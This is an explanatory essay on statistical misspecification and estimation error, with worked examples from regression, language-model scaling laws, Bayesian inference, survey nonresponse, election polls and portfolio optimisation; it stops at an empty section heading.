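# Model misspecification and estimation error as sources of bad AI judgment

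## Two ways for a model to be wrong

A model fitted to data can be wrong because of misspecification, estimation error, or both. A model is misspecified when its assumptions cannot represent the process behind the data, or the goal its builders had in mind, so that even its best version is wrong. Estimation error is the additional error that arises when limited data or imperfect training keep the fitted model from reaching that best version. The distinction applies to a regression line through house prices as much as to a large language model. The two problems need different remedies. More data reduces estimation error but does not fix misspecification. Loosening the model's assumptions can fix misspecification, though it often makes estimation harder.

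*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) traces one version of the distinction, approximation/estimation, to the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s, which founded statistical learning theory. It traces a closely related version, bias/variance, to a 1992 paper on neural networks by Geman and co-authors. Many later writers mistakenly treat the two as the same, which causes a good deal of confusion about why AI systems fail.

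### Assumptions and targets

A model here is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction. The target is what the prediction should match, usually an outcome in the world but sometimes an answer or action that people want. Someone first chooses a family of candidate rules, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of a certain design and size. Fitting then picks one rule from the family by adjusting its parameters. Every choice that narrows the family is an assumption, including choices about random scatter, which are easy to overlook.

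*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) gives the standard definition: a model is misspecified if the truth lies outside the family of distributions the model can represent. In the paper's example, the scatter around a curve has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, but the modeller assumes a bell curve. Even with unlimited data, the fitted distribution would not match the true one. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that has to predict the steering angle where a lane splits in two. If its builders assumed a single bell curve of fixed width, the best fit centres the curve on the average of left and right, and the car drives between the lanes. A bigger network does not help, because its output is still restricted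 to a single bell curve.

That network still gets the average angle exactly right, so scoring it only on averages would reveal no error. A model is either misspecified or not, and Kato and colleagues hold that every real-world model is. But how much the misspecification matters depends on the loss, the rule for scoring errors. From here on, the loss is squared error unless another is named.

### Splitting the error by its cause

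Picture three predictors. One is ideal and gives the true average outcome for every input. Another is the best member of the chosen family. The last is the model that somebody actually fitted. The ideal predictor still misses, because outcomes contain randomness that no model with the same inputs could predict; that is the irreducible noise. The step from the ideal predictor to the best in the family adds the approximation error, and the step from there to the fitted model adds the estimation error:

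expected error = irreducible noise + approximation error + estimation error

Each term is the difference between one predictor's error and the next one's, so the sum holds for any loss. Approximation error remains even with unlimited data from the same source. Estimation error in this broad sense comes from having too little data and from a training procedure that stops short of the best fit to that data. Brown and Ali treat the training part separately and call it optimisation error.

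### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true outcome is y = x² plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The modeller does not know this and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The model is misspecified because no straight line can match the curve y = x².

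With unlimited data, the fitted line would be y = x − 1/6, which is slightly above the curve in the middle and below it at both ends. The gap between the curve and the line is x² − x + 1/6, and the average of its square over the interval is 1/180, or about 0.0056. This is the approximation error, and it does not depend on the sample size.

With only n observations, noise shifts and tilts the fitted line. To first order, each parameter fitted by least squares increases the estimation error by the noise variance divided by n. A line has two parameters (slope and intercept) and the noise variance is 0.3² = 0.09, so the estimation error is about 0.18/n.

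| Observations | Approximation error | Estimation error | Estimation error as share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0056 | 0.0180 | 76% |
| 32 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0056 | 0.0018 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0002 | 3% |

The world and the model are the same in every row, but which error dominates depends on the amount of data. At ten observations, someone who wanted better predictions should collect more data. At a thousand, the line's wrong shape accounts for about 97% of the reducible error, so more data would barely help and the line has to be replaced. The amount of noise also matters. Doubling its standard deviation to 0.6 moves the crossover from 32 observations to about 130.

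The irreducible noise, at 0.09, is much larger than either of the other terms, so total error falls only from about 0.114 to 0.096 as the sample grows from ten to a thousand, and you can learn little about either cause from the total alone. The two causes are also not quite independent. If the inputs are random instead of evenly spaced, the part of the curve that the line cannot fit acts as extra noise and adds about 0.014/n to the estimation error, which moves the crossover to n = 35.

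Developers of language models do the same bookkeeping on a much larger scale. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss of several hundred training runs with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) of training text. E stands for the unpredictability of text itself, the N term for what a perfectly trained model of finite size still misses, and the D term for finite data and a finite number of training steps. Chinchilla, the model they built on this analysis, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Put those numbers into their unrounded coefficients and the size term comes to about 0.085 and the data term to about 0.142, so estimation error looks clearly larger.

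In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published figure, refitted the formula, and found that the original optimiser had stopped too early. Their coefficients give about 0.081 for size and 0.075 for data, which are roughly equal given the wide standard errors. So estimation error appeared to dominate in Chinchilla largely because the formula, itself a small model, had been imperfectly trained.

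A plain sum of a size term and a data term also assumes that extra data helps small and large models equally. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in two large sets of training runs that increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. On their own runs, this reduced the average error in predicting the loss of models beyond the fitted range in both size and data from 5.17% to 0.70%, though on the other set the error barely changed (2.46% to 2.31%). The three-part split still holds, because it is true by definition, and estimation error in their formula still vanishes as data grows. But the size of that error depends on the size of the model as well as the amount of data, just as the straight line's estimation error depended on having two parameters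 to fit.

### Splitting the error by what repeats

The better-known split starts from a thought experiment. Repeat the whole exercise many times, collect the answers, and compare them with their own average. Bias is the gap between that average and the truth; variance is the spread of the answers around the average. For squared error,

expected error = irreducible noise + squared bias + variance

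The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives this identity from basic properties of averages, and it holds for almost any way of fitting a model.

For the straight line the two splits give the same numbers. Over many data sets the fitted lines average out to the best line, so the squared bias is 1/180 and the variance is 0.18/n. It is tempting to conclude that bias is just another word for approximation error and variance another word for estimation error. Brown and Ali prove that this is a peculiarity of ordinary least squares. The general relation is

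squared bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = estimation variance + optimisation error

Estimation bias is the difference in error between the average fitted model and the best model in the family. Estimation variance is the extra error that arises because fitted models vary around that average as the training data change. Optimisation error is the extra error from imperfect training.

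Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit simple, can bias a model even when its assumptions are correct. Suppose the truth is a line through the origin with slope 2, and the modeller fits a line through the origin but adds a penalty of λ times the squared slope. The fitted slope then averages 2S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared inputs. If λ equals S, the average slope is 1, half the true value, even though the approximation error is zero. This bias is part of estimation error because it fades as data accumulate and S outgrows a fixed λ. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows the same effect in neural networks, where regularisation flattens the hardest part of a curve that the network family could represent, and argues that common uncertainty estimates leave out this kind of bias.

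Variance can also arise when data are plentiful. Suppose we return to the line and the parabola with a million observations, and fit the line using an optimiser that starts from a random position and stops early. Each run returns a different line. The model is as misspecified as before, and the data already determine the best-fitting line almost exactly, so collecting another million observations would not reduce the variation. It comes from stopping the optimiser early, and would shrink with longer training.

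Estimation bias can also be negative. A regression stump is a model that predicts one constant below some threshold and another above it. The average of two stumps with different thresholds has three steps, so it is not a stump, and it may fit better than any single stump could. Brown and Ali ran an experiment of this kind with regression trees, which are stumps split further. Beyond a depth of six, the bias fell to zero while the approximation error stayed above zero. A measured bias of zero therefore does not prove that a model's assumptions are right.

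### Sample, training run, query

Any figure for bias or variance depends on what somebody repeated to get it. There are three candidates, and they answer different questions.

Classical statistics defines variance by how much the answer changes when the model is refitted to newly drawn data sets of the same size. The straight line's 0.18/n is a variance of this kind. Measuring it this way is impractical for a large language model, because it would take many training corpora and a full training run on each.

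Repeating the training run keeps the data fixed and changes only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports such a test, with the same corpus, settings and benchmark throughout and no randomness in how the model picked its words. The benchmark had a thousand items, which gives a sampling error of about ±3.4 percentage points. The variation between seeds was roughly twice as large, so differences that the project had attributed to training recipes could have come from the seed alone. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds on several benchmarks, and still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed.

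The easiest thing to repeat is the query. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same question to one trained model at least 30 times and compute bias and variance over the answers, noting that this departs from classical usage. The spread in the answers is rerun variance, and a later section discusses their measurements. Repeating the query instead of the training changes what bias means. If an unlucky data sample or seed has left a model with a fixed wrong belief, the model will repeat the mistake at every query. The mistake then counts as bias, though it would count as variance across models trained on fresh samples or with fresh seeds. A high share of bias across queries is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model's assumptions are wrong.

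Even a study that repeats both data sampling and training can attribute the same variance to different sources. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) examines double descent, the pattern in which a model's test error rises and then falls again as the model grows. Researchers wanted to know whether the peak came from variance due to the data or variance due to training. The usual method holds one source fixed, measures the variance from the other, and attributes the remainder to the fixed source. Depending on which source is held fixed, the method attributes the peak to training or to the data. The results differ because part of the variance arises only from the combination, when particular starting weights work badly with a particular data set, and each order of calculation assigns this joint part to a different source.

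The choice of test questions adds another kind of randomness, which comes from the exam rather than the model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, another answers 52, and neither ever changes its answers. The gap still means little, because a fresh draw of 100 questions would typically move either score by about five. Wang calls this "data noise", while Jiménez and colleagues use the similar term "data uncertainty" for the effect of drawing different training data. Other terms are also used inconsistently. Kato and colleagues at one point use "approximation error" for the part of the error that shrinks with more data, the reverse of its meaning in learning theory. Anyone comparing published shares therefore needs to check first what each study repeated and what it averaged over.

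### When the test differs from the training

Everything so far assumes that people use a model under the conditions in which they fitted it, and judge it on what they care about. Three more terms describe cases where these assumptions may fail. Shift is a difference between the conditions of fitting and the conditions of use. In the example above, shift would occur if someone applied the line to inputs between 1 and 2, where the parabola rises away from it. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use to train or judge a system in place of what they want, such as a user's approval in place of a correct answer.

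## Wrong assumptions and why more data does not remove them

As data accumulated, the fitted line approached the line closest to the parabola, not the parabola itself. Most fitting methods behave this way when the truth lies outside the model family, but what "closest" means depends on how the method scores errors.

### The closest wrong model

The commonest method is maximum likelihood, which picks the member of the family that gives the observed data the highest probability. It does this by maximising the average of log p(y) over the observations, where p(y) is the probability a candidate gives to the outcome y. As observations accumulate, that average approaches its long-run value, so the fit approaches the candidate with the highest long-run average. That candidate also has the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth:

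KL divergence = long-run average of [log p*(y) − log p(y)]

Here p* is the true distribution. Its term is the same for every candidate, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the average of log p(y). The divergence is zero only for a candidate that matches the truth. Halbert White set out this theory for misspecified models in 1982. Statisticians often call the closest member the "pseudo-truth". If a model assumes bell-curve scatter of a fixed width, log p(y) is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so the closest line is the least-squares line. The closest member may still be useless, like the bell curve that steers the car between the lanes.

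Bayesian fitting also usually settles on the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, as Robert Berk showed in 1966. It starts with prior weights on the candidates and multiplies each weight by the probability the candidate gave the data; the result is the posterior. Suppose two candidates are both wrong, but one is closer to the truth by 0.01. Each observation then adds 0.01, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. After 1,000 observations, those odds have typically grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The posterior ends up with almost all its weight on the better candidate, although neither is right.

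The usual intervals have the same defect. At x = 0.5, the parabola's height is 0.25 and the best line's is 0.33. With ten observations, a 95% interval for the line's height there extends about 0.2 either way and usually includes the true value. With a hundred, it extends 0.06 and usually misses the true value, and with ten thousand, it extends 0.006 and will almost certainly miss it. The interval measures only uncertainty about which line is best, because its calculation assumes that the true relationship is a line.

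### When Bayesian fitting misses even the best model

Convergence to the closest member of the family requires certain conditions, and it can fail in problems that look harmless. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which the true average of y is zero at every x. For each observation, they flipped a simulated fair coin. On heads, they drew x from between −1 and 1 and made y pure noise. On tails, they set both to zero. They then fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 50, with a prior that gave the simplest ones substantial weight. Every polynomial model wrongly assumed equal noise at every x, but the family contained the correct curve, the flat line y = 0.

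As the sample grew, the posterior weight shifted to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predicted badly. The noiseless points caused this, even though they lie exactly on the correct curve. Standard Bayesian fitting did well when it used only the noisy points, for which the equal-noise assumption holds.

This happens because a Bayesian prediction averages over many candidates. When wiggly polynomials agree near x = 0, where the data have no noise, and disagree elsewhere, where the data are noisy, their blended prediction is narrow near 0 and broad elsewhere. This blend gives the data a higher probability than any single polynomial can, so Bayes' theorem puts more weight on the wiggly polynomials. But the wiggles make the predicted average less accurate, which increases the squared error.

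This case complicates the rule that more data reduces estimation error. The family contains the right curve, so the approximation error under squared error is zero and the poor fit comes entirely from estimation error. A wrong assumption about noise keeps that error from shrinking as data is added. In a variant with a single large model, the fit eventually recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would have needed.

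Grünwald and van Ommen propose fixing this failure by giving the data less weight. Their method, SafeBayes, raises the probability of the data to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. A rate of 1 is ordinary Bayesian fitting, and a rate of 0 ignores the data. SafeBayes chooses the rate by testing how well the earlier observations predict each next one. With 100 data points from the coin-tossing example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did hardly any worse than the standard method. Their evidence comes from simulations, and they say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same failure. SafeBayes also only steers the fit back towards the best model in the family, which helps if that model is good enough for the purpose.

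### The simple machine

Often it is not good enough, particularly when someone wants to know the value of a physical quantity. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, study an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y. In the ideal model y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction and other losses reduce the output as effort rises, so that the real curve is

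y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4 the machine produces 2.17 units of work, where the ideal model with the true efficiency predicts 2.6. An engineer who leaves out friction would fit a straight line through the origin and read off its slope. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a talk on uncertainty quantification, lists the resulting estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets:

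| Range of effort observed | 11 observations | 31 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.529 (0.011) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

The one estimate close to 0.65 comes from a small sample and is close by luck, since tripling the data moves it away. In the bottom row, the true value is about 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and about 17 with 91. The estimate also converges to a different value in each range, because the best-fitting slope depends on how much friction the observed part of the curve contains. An engineer with data from only one range would see none of this, and the real curve bends so gently that it takes a lot of data to notice the bend.

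Measuring over a better range may not help either. In O'Hagan's second example, a model of an object that heats up and then cools uses a slightly wrong formula for the cooling. Fitted to 91 early measurements, the model gave a peak temperature of 19.4, when the true peak was 12.2. Measurements over a period four times as long brought the estimated peak to 11.9, but they moved the estimated initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8, further from its true value of 10.

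An obvious remedy is to admit that the model is incomplete and add a term for whatever it leaves out:

observation = βx + δ(x) + noise

In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed treating the discrepancy δ(x) as an unknown smooth curve, using a Gaussian process (a prior over smooth curves) centred on zero. For the simple machine, adding this term makes the posterior for β much wider and stops it from getting worse with more data, but the posterior still misses 0.65. Predictions within the observed range become accurate and improve with more data. Predictions beyond that range become unreliable, and more observations within the range do not help.

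The data cannot separate β from δ. A β of 0.65 reproduces the real curve exactly if δ falls increasingly below zero, and a β of 0.5 does so with a different δ. Even unlimited data would leave every value of β possible, so the choice between them depends on the prior. According to *General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models* (2021), the value this approach estimates depends on the covariance function of the Gaussian process, which sets how smooth and how large δ is likely to be. To avoid this, Tuo and Wu proposed defining the target as the parameter value that brings the model closest to reality in squared distance. This target is definite, but for the simple machine observed evenly between 0.1 and 4 it is 0.565, which is not the machine's efficiency.

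Knowing something about friction does help. Losses are zero at zero effort and grow with effort, so O'Hagan required δ and its slope to be zero at the origin and the slope to be negative at two points further along. *Learning about physical parameters* concludes that only realistic priors on the discrepancy recover the true parameter. To learn the efficiency from the data, the engineer therefore needs to know roughly how the model is wrong. Someone who only wants predictions under familiar conditions needs to know much less, and a misspecified model may predict well there.

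### Who answers the survey

Even estimating a population average from a sample average assumes that whether people answer is unrelated to what their answer would be. Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the error when this assumption fails, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

Take a population of N people. Let G be a person's answer, and let R be 1 if the survey records it and 0 if not. The survey records n people, a fraction f = n/N. For a person picked at random from the whole population, the average of R is f. The sample average equals the average of R × G divided by the average of R, because people with R = 0 contribute nothing. Subtract the population average of G, and the error becomes

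error = (average of RG − average of R × average of G) / f

The top of the fraction is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. As R is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Write σ for the standard deviation of G, and divide by f:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The formula needs no assumption about how people came to respond. It does need their recorded answers to be true.

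Under simple random sampling, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size in a single sample. For the roughly 140 million people who voted in the 2016 US presidential election, that is less than 0.0001. When respondents select themselves, nothing keeps ρ that small. Using a large online survey from that election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for respondents' stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. The minus sign means that Trump voters were less likely to be counted as Trump voters.

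To see what this does, find the random sample that would have the same expected squared error. For a random sample of size m, small compared with the population, that error is σ²/m. Setting it equal to the square of Meng's expression gives

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

If 1% of a population chooses to answer a survey, and the correlation ρ between whether people respond and what their answer would be is 0.005, the equivalent random sample size m is about 400. In a country with 231 million eligible voters, 2.3 million self-selected answers are then as accurate as 400 random ones. On an evenly split question, the error is about 2.5 percentage points, while the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points.

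A correlation of 0.005 is larger than it sounds, because when only 1% of people respond to an evenly split question, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1 even if everyone who responds is on the same side. At that response rate, a correlation of 0.005 means that 1.05% of one side responds and 0.95% of the other.

These response rates also explain why a larger survey of the same kind does not help. Suppose the organisers double their effort and get answers from 2.1% of one side and 1.9% of the other. The sample is still 52.5% to 47.5%, so the error is still 2.5 points and the effective sample is still 400. The larger sample lowers √((1 − f)/f), but ρ rises to about 0.007 and cancels the gain.

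### Large surveys against a small one

The formula can only give ρ if the true value is known, because everyone in the sample has R = 1, so the sample has no direct information about who stays out. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States allowed a rare check because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with that count from January to May 2021. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse got about 75,000 responses per wave from households it could reach by text message or email. The third, by Axios and Ipsos, got only about 1,000 responses per wave, from a panel recruited by post at random addresses. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had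 no internet at home.

By mid-May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14, and Axios-Ipsos by 4.2. The Axios-Ipsos 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Household Pulse intervals missed it in almost every wave, and the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to show on a graph. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below ten. Its 17-point error in May is about the standard error of a random sample of nine people.

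The CDC count also has errors, mostly from late reports, but the pattern held when Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of 5% and 10% in it. One clear cause is that the Facebook survey did not weight its answers by education, and people without a college degree, who were less often vaccinated, made up far too little of its sample. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, yet it still missed by 14 points. Its respondents must have differed from other people in ways that those categories do not capture.

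Both large surveys also exaggerated the rise in vaccination, because their errors were a few percentage points in January and grew as vaccination spread.

### Polls that miss together

A single survey cannot separate bias from variance, but several polls of the same election can, because they can be compared with each other and with the actual vote. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) covers 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most reported margins of error imply. Intervals that should include the result 95% of the time did so for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

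Their statistical model then splits the error within each election. Both bias and variance here are taken over all the polls for one race.

| Office | Typical total error | Average size of bias | Average spread (standard deviation) | Spread under random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| President (by state) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

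Subtracting the squared spread from the squared total error leaves the part due to bias, which is roughly 40 to 50% of the squared error in Senate and governor races and about a quarter in presidential races. These shares are rough because the columns are averaged differently. They would also be higher if the model counted lasting differences between polling firms as bias instead of variance.

The choice of what to average over matters even more. Averaged over all the elections, the polls show almost no bias, because misses in favour of Republicans and Democrats cancel out. That cancellation doesn't help someone forecasting a single race. Averaging ten independent Senate polls would cut the spread from 2.8 points to 0.9, but their shared error of about 2 points would remain. Biases are also partly shared across races, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50 for different offices in the same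 state and year.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters make similar errors because they share assumptions. Most of them have trouble reaching the same groups, and they use similar rules for deciding who is likely to vote, so a surprise in turnout affects them all. This kind of analysis also typically drops undecided voters from the count, which amounts to assuming that they will split like everyone else. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) extended the model to the 2016 presidential election and found much more bias than in earlier ones. The high number of undecided voters accounted for a sizeable part of the increase. Margins of error leave all this out. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post that returns to these polls, lists coverage, nonresponse, measurement and model misspecification among the errors that a margin of error can omit.

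### One data set, 164 teams

Researchers with the same data may not even agree on how to measure what they are studying, whereas pollsters at least agree on what they are trying to predict. For *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams of finance researchers the same 720 million trade records, covering 17 years of trading in a European stock-index future. Each team had to estimate the average yearly percentage change in six features of the market.

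The study measures the spread between teams by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, because a few teams gave absurd answers (one had market efficiency rising by 74,491% a year). Each team also reported a standard error for its own estimate. Multiplied by 1.35, a standard error becomes the interquartile range that sampling alone would produce under a bell curve, so the two can be compared in percentage points:

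| Yearly change in | Spread between teams | Spread implied by the median standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Realised bid-ask spread | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Realised spread on client orders | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of market orders in client orders | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 21.4 | 13.1 |

The two kinds of uncertainty are similar in size. The teams' disagreement was twice the sampling error for market efficiency, an abstract idea that each team had to turn into a number, but smaller than the sampling error for the two questions about simple proportions. A longer record of trades would reduce the standard errors but not the disagreement, since much of it came from choices such as whether to compare price movements over seconds and minutes or over days and months. Teams that used short intervals tended to find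 that efficiency had fallen, while some that used long ones found that it had risen.

It is hard to say how much of this spread comes from misspecification. Nobody knows the true change in market efficiency, and Menkveld and colleagues argue that no single analysis is the right one, so the study can measure the spread of the estimates but not their bias. Some of the spread was error, because teams whose code reproduced their results better also disagreed less. The spread fell by 47% after the teams received anonymous reviews, read the five best-rated papers and revised their answers. The teams may have corrected mistakes, or they may have adopted the same assumptions, in which case they now share any error in those assumptions.

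### Can a flexible model escape?

The straight line and the simple machine both fail because someone chose a model that was too rigid. Modern neural networks can approximate almost any function, so it is reasonable to ask whether misspecification is mostly a problem of older methods.

The objection is largely right about errors of shape. A quadratic model removes the parabola problem completely, and the discrepancy term gave accurate predictions for the simple machine within the observed range. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough neural network can represent practically any relationship between inputs and outputs. But Kato and colleagues point out that the theorem does not ensure that training will find the right network, and that the network may have to be impractically large. Flexibility in one part of a model also does not correct rigid assumptions elsewhere. The polynomials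 of Grünwald and van Ommen could bend in fifty ways but still assumed equal noise everywhere, and the extra freedom allowed the fit to go wrong.

The more serious limit is that a flexible model learns whatever its data contain. A perfect model of the Facebook survey would reproduce the vaccination rate of people who answer surveys on Facebook. Adjusting for age, education and location would correct the estimate only if respondents and non-respondents with the same characteristics were vaccinated at the same rate, which is another assumption about people who are not in the data. Modelling the decision to respond also requires such an assumption, because the sample contains nobody who declined.

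Flexibility also doesn't help when the target is wrong. It can't be used to determine which of the 164 teams measured the right thing, and it made predictions about the simple machine accurate without making it possible to estimate the machine's efficiency. If an AI developer trains a model on a proxy such as users' approval, a more flexible model will predict approval more accurately, including where people approve of wrong answers.

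In each of these cases the missing information must come from outside the data set, for example from an engineer who knows how friction behaves or from a count of doses. For surveys it can come from a small random sample. If everyone responds, such a sample of 1,000 people is more informative about the 2016 electorate than the answers of the 2.3 million volunteers, which are about as informative as a random sample of 400.

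## Estimation noise and why simpler wrong models can win

The large vaccine surveys had plenty of data, but from unrepresentative samples. Investors and political forecasters more often have to estimate many quantities from only a few relevant past cases. When data are that scarce, a model that its users know is wrong can predict better than one whose assumptions are right.

### How the right model loses

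Take the straight line and the parabola again. Suppose the modeller suspects a curve and considers two richer families: quadratics, which have three parameters, and fifth-degree polynomials, which have six. Both contain the true curve, so their approximation error is zero. But each parameter still adds about 0.09/n to the estimation error. Approximation and estimation error together come to:

| Observations | Straight line | Quadratic | Fifth-degree polynomial |
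|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0236 | 0.0270 | 0.0540 |
| 30 | 0.0116 | 0.0090 | 0.0180 |
| 100 | 0.0074 | 0.0027 | 0.0054 |

With ten observations, the line predicts better than the quadratic and the fifth-degree polynomial, although only the line is misspecified. The quadratic overtakes the line at about 16 observations, and the fifth-degree polynomial overtakes it at about 65. An extra parameter improves predictions only if it lowers the approximation error by more than the noise variance divided by the number of observations, so noisier data favour simpler models.

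Being simple is not enough, though. A horizontal line has only one parameter, but its approximation error is 0.089, and the sloping line beats it once there are two or more observations. The sloping line does well on small samples because the parabola is nearly straight over this range.

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) apply this reasoning to human judgment. They review evidence that ignoring some of the available information, as rules of thumb called heuristics do, can make judgments more accurate. Psychologists had mostly thought that heuristics saved effort but reduced accuracy. One heuristic, take-the-best, can help a person guess which of two cities is larger. The person checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides based on the first clue that differs between the cities. Clues might include whether a city is a capital or has a major airport.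 Deciding this way amounts to assuming that no combination of weaker clues could outweigh a stronger one, which is usually false.

The rule has an advantage because it needs only a ranking of the clues. A regression has to estimate a weight for every clue, and each weight depends on all the others, so with a few dozen known cities the weights vary a lot from sample to sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a biased mind can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one that relies on more elaborate, general-purpose methods. They don't claim that simple rules always win, and they treat which rule suits which environment as an empirical question.

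### Equal weights against optimal ones

Finance researchers have tested this idea on a large scale. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best trade-off between expected return and variance. His method requires the expected return and variance of every asset and the covariance of every pair. For 25 assets, that means 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances, which analysts typically estimate from the last 60 or 120 months of returns. The naive alternative, called 1/N, puts an equal share into each of the N assets and requires no estimates. It would be optimal only if each asset's expected return were proportional to its covariance with the equal-weighted portfolio, which nobody believes is exactly true.

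DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 models on seven datasets of monthly returns. Most of the models were extensions of Markowitz's method designed to reduce estimation error. None was consistently better than 1/N in Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), in the risk-free return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, or in the amount of trading required.

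An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), illustrates how small errors grow. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best split is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into that asset, financed by a 535% short position in the other. An error of one percentage point is not unusual here, because even with ten years of data, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

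The draft also reports monthly Sharpe ratios for Markowitz's original method, with weights computed once in hindsight from the whole data set and once, as a real investor would have to, from the preceding 120 months:

| Data | Optimised in hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
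| US stocks grouped by size and value, with four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

DeMiguel and colleagues attribute the gap between the first and last columns to 1/N's wrong assumption, and the drop between the first and second columns to estimation error. Both interpretations rely on the first column, whose scores are too high because the weights are tested on the same data that produced them. A later section explains why picking the best-looking option inflates its score. The drop could also partly reflect changes in the market.

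A formula in the draft avoids these complications by assuming that returns follow a fixed distribution. If the covariances are known and only the expected returns have to be estimated, 1/N does better on average when

S*² − S₁² < N/M

Here S* is the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio, S₁ is the true Sharpe ratio of the equal-weighted portfolio, and M is the number of months of data. The left side measures the loss from 1/N being the wrong rule, and the right side measures the loss from estimation error when optimising. Like the straight line's 0.18/n, the right side is the number of things to estimate divided by the amount of data.

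Suppose the best portfolio has a true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15 and equal weights give 0.12. The squares of these ratios differ by 0.0081, so optimising 25 assets takes 25/0.0081, or about 3,100 months of data, before it beats equal weights. DeMiguel and colleagues use values calibrated to the US stock market, treat the covariances as unknown too, and arrive at about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. If the true Sharpe ratios were 0.4 and 0.2, however, the same formula gives only about 210 months for 25 assets. The case for equal weights therefore depends on how much better the best portfolio is, which is hard to estimate.

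### Later tests and replies

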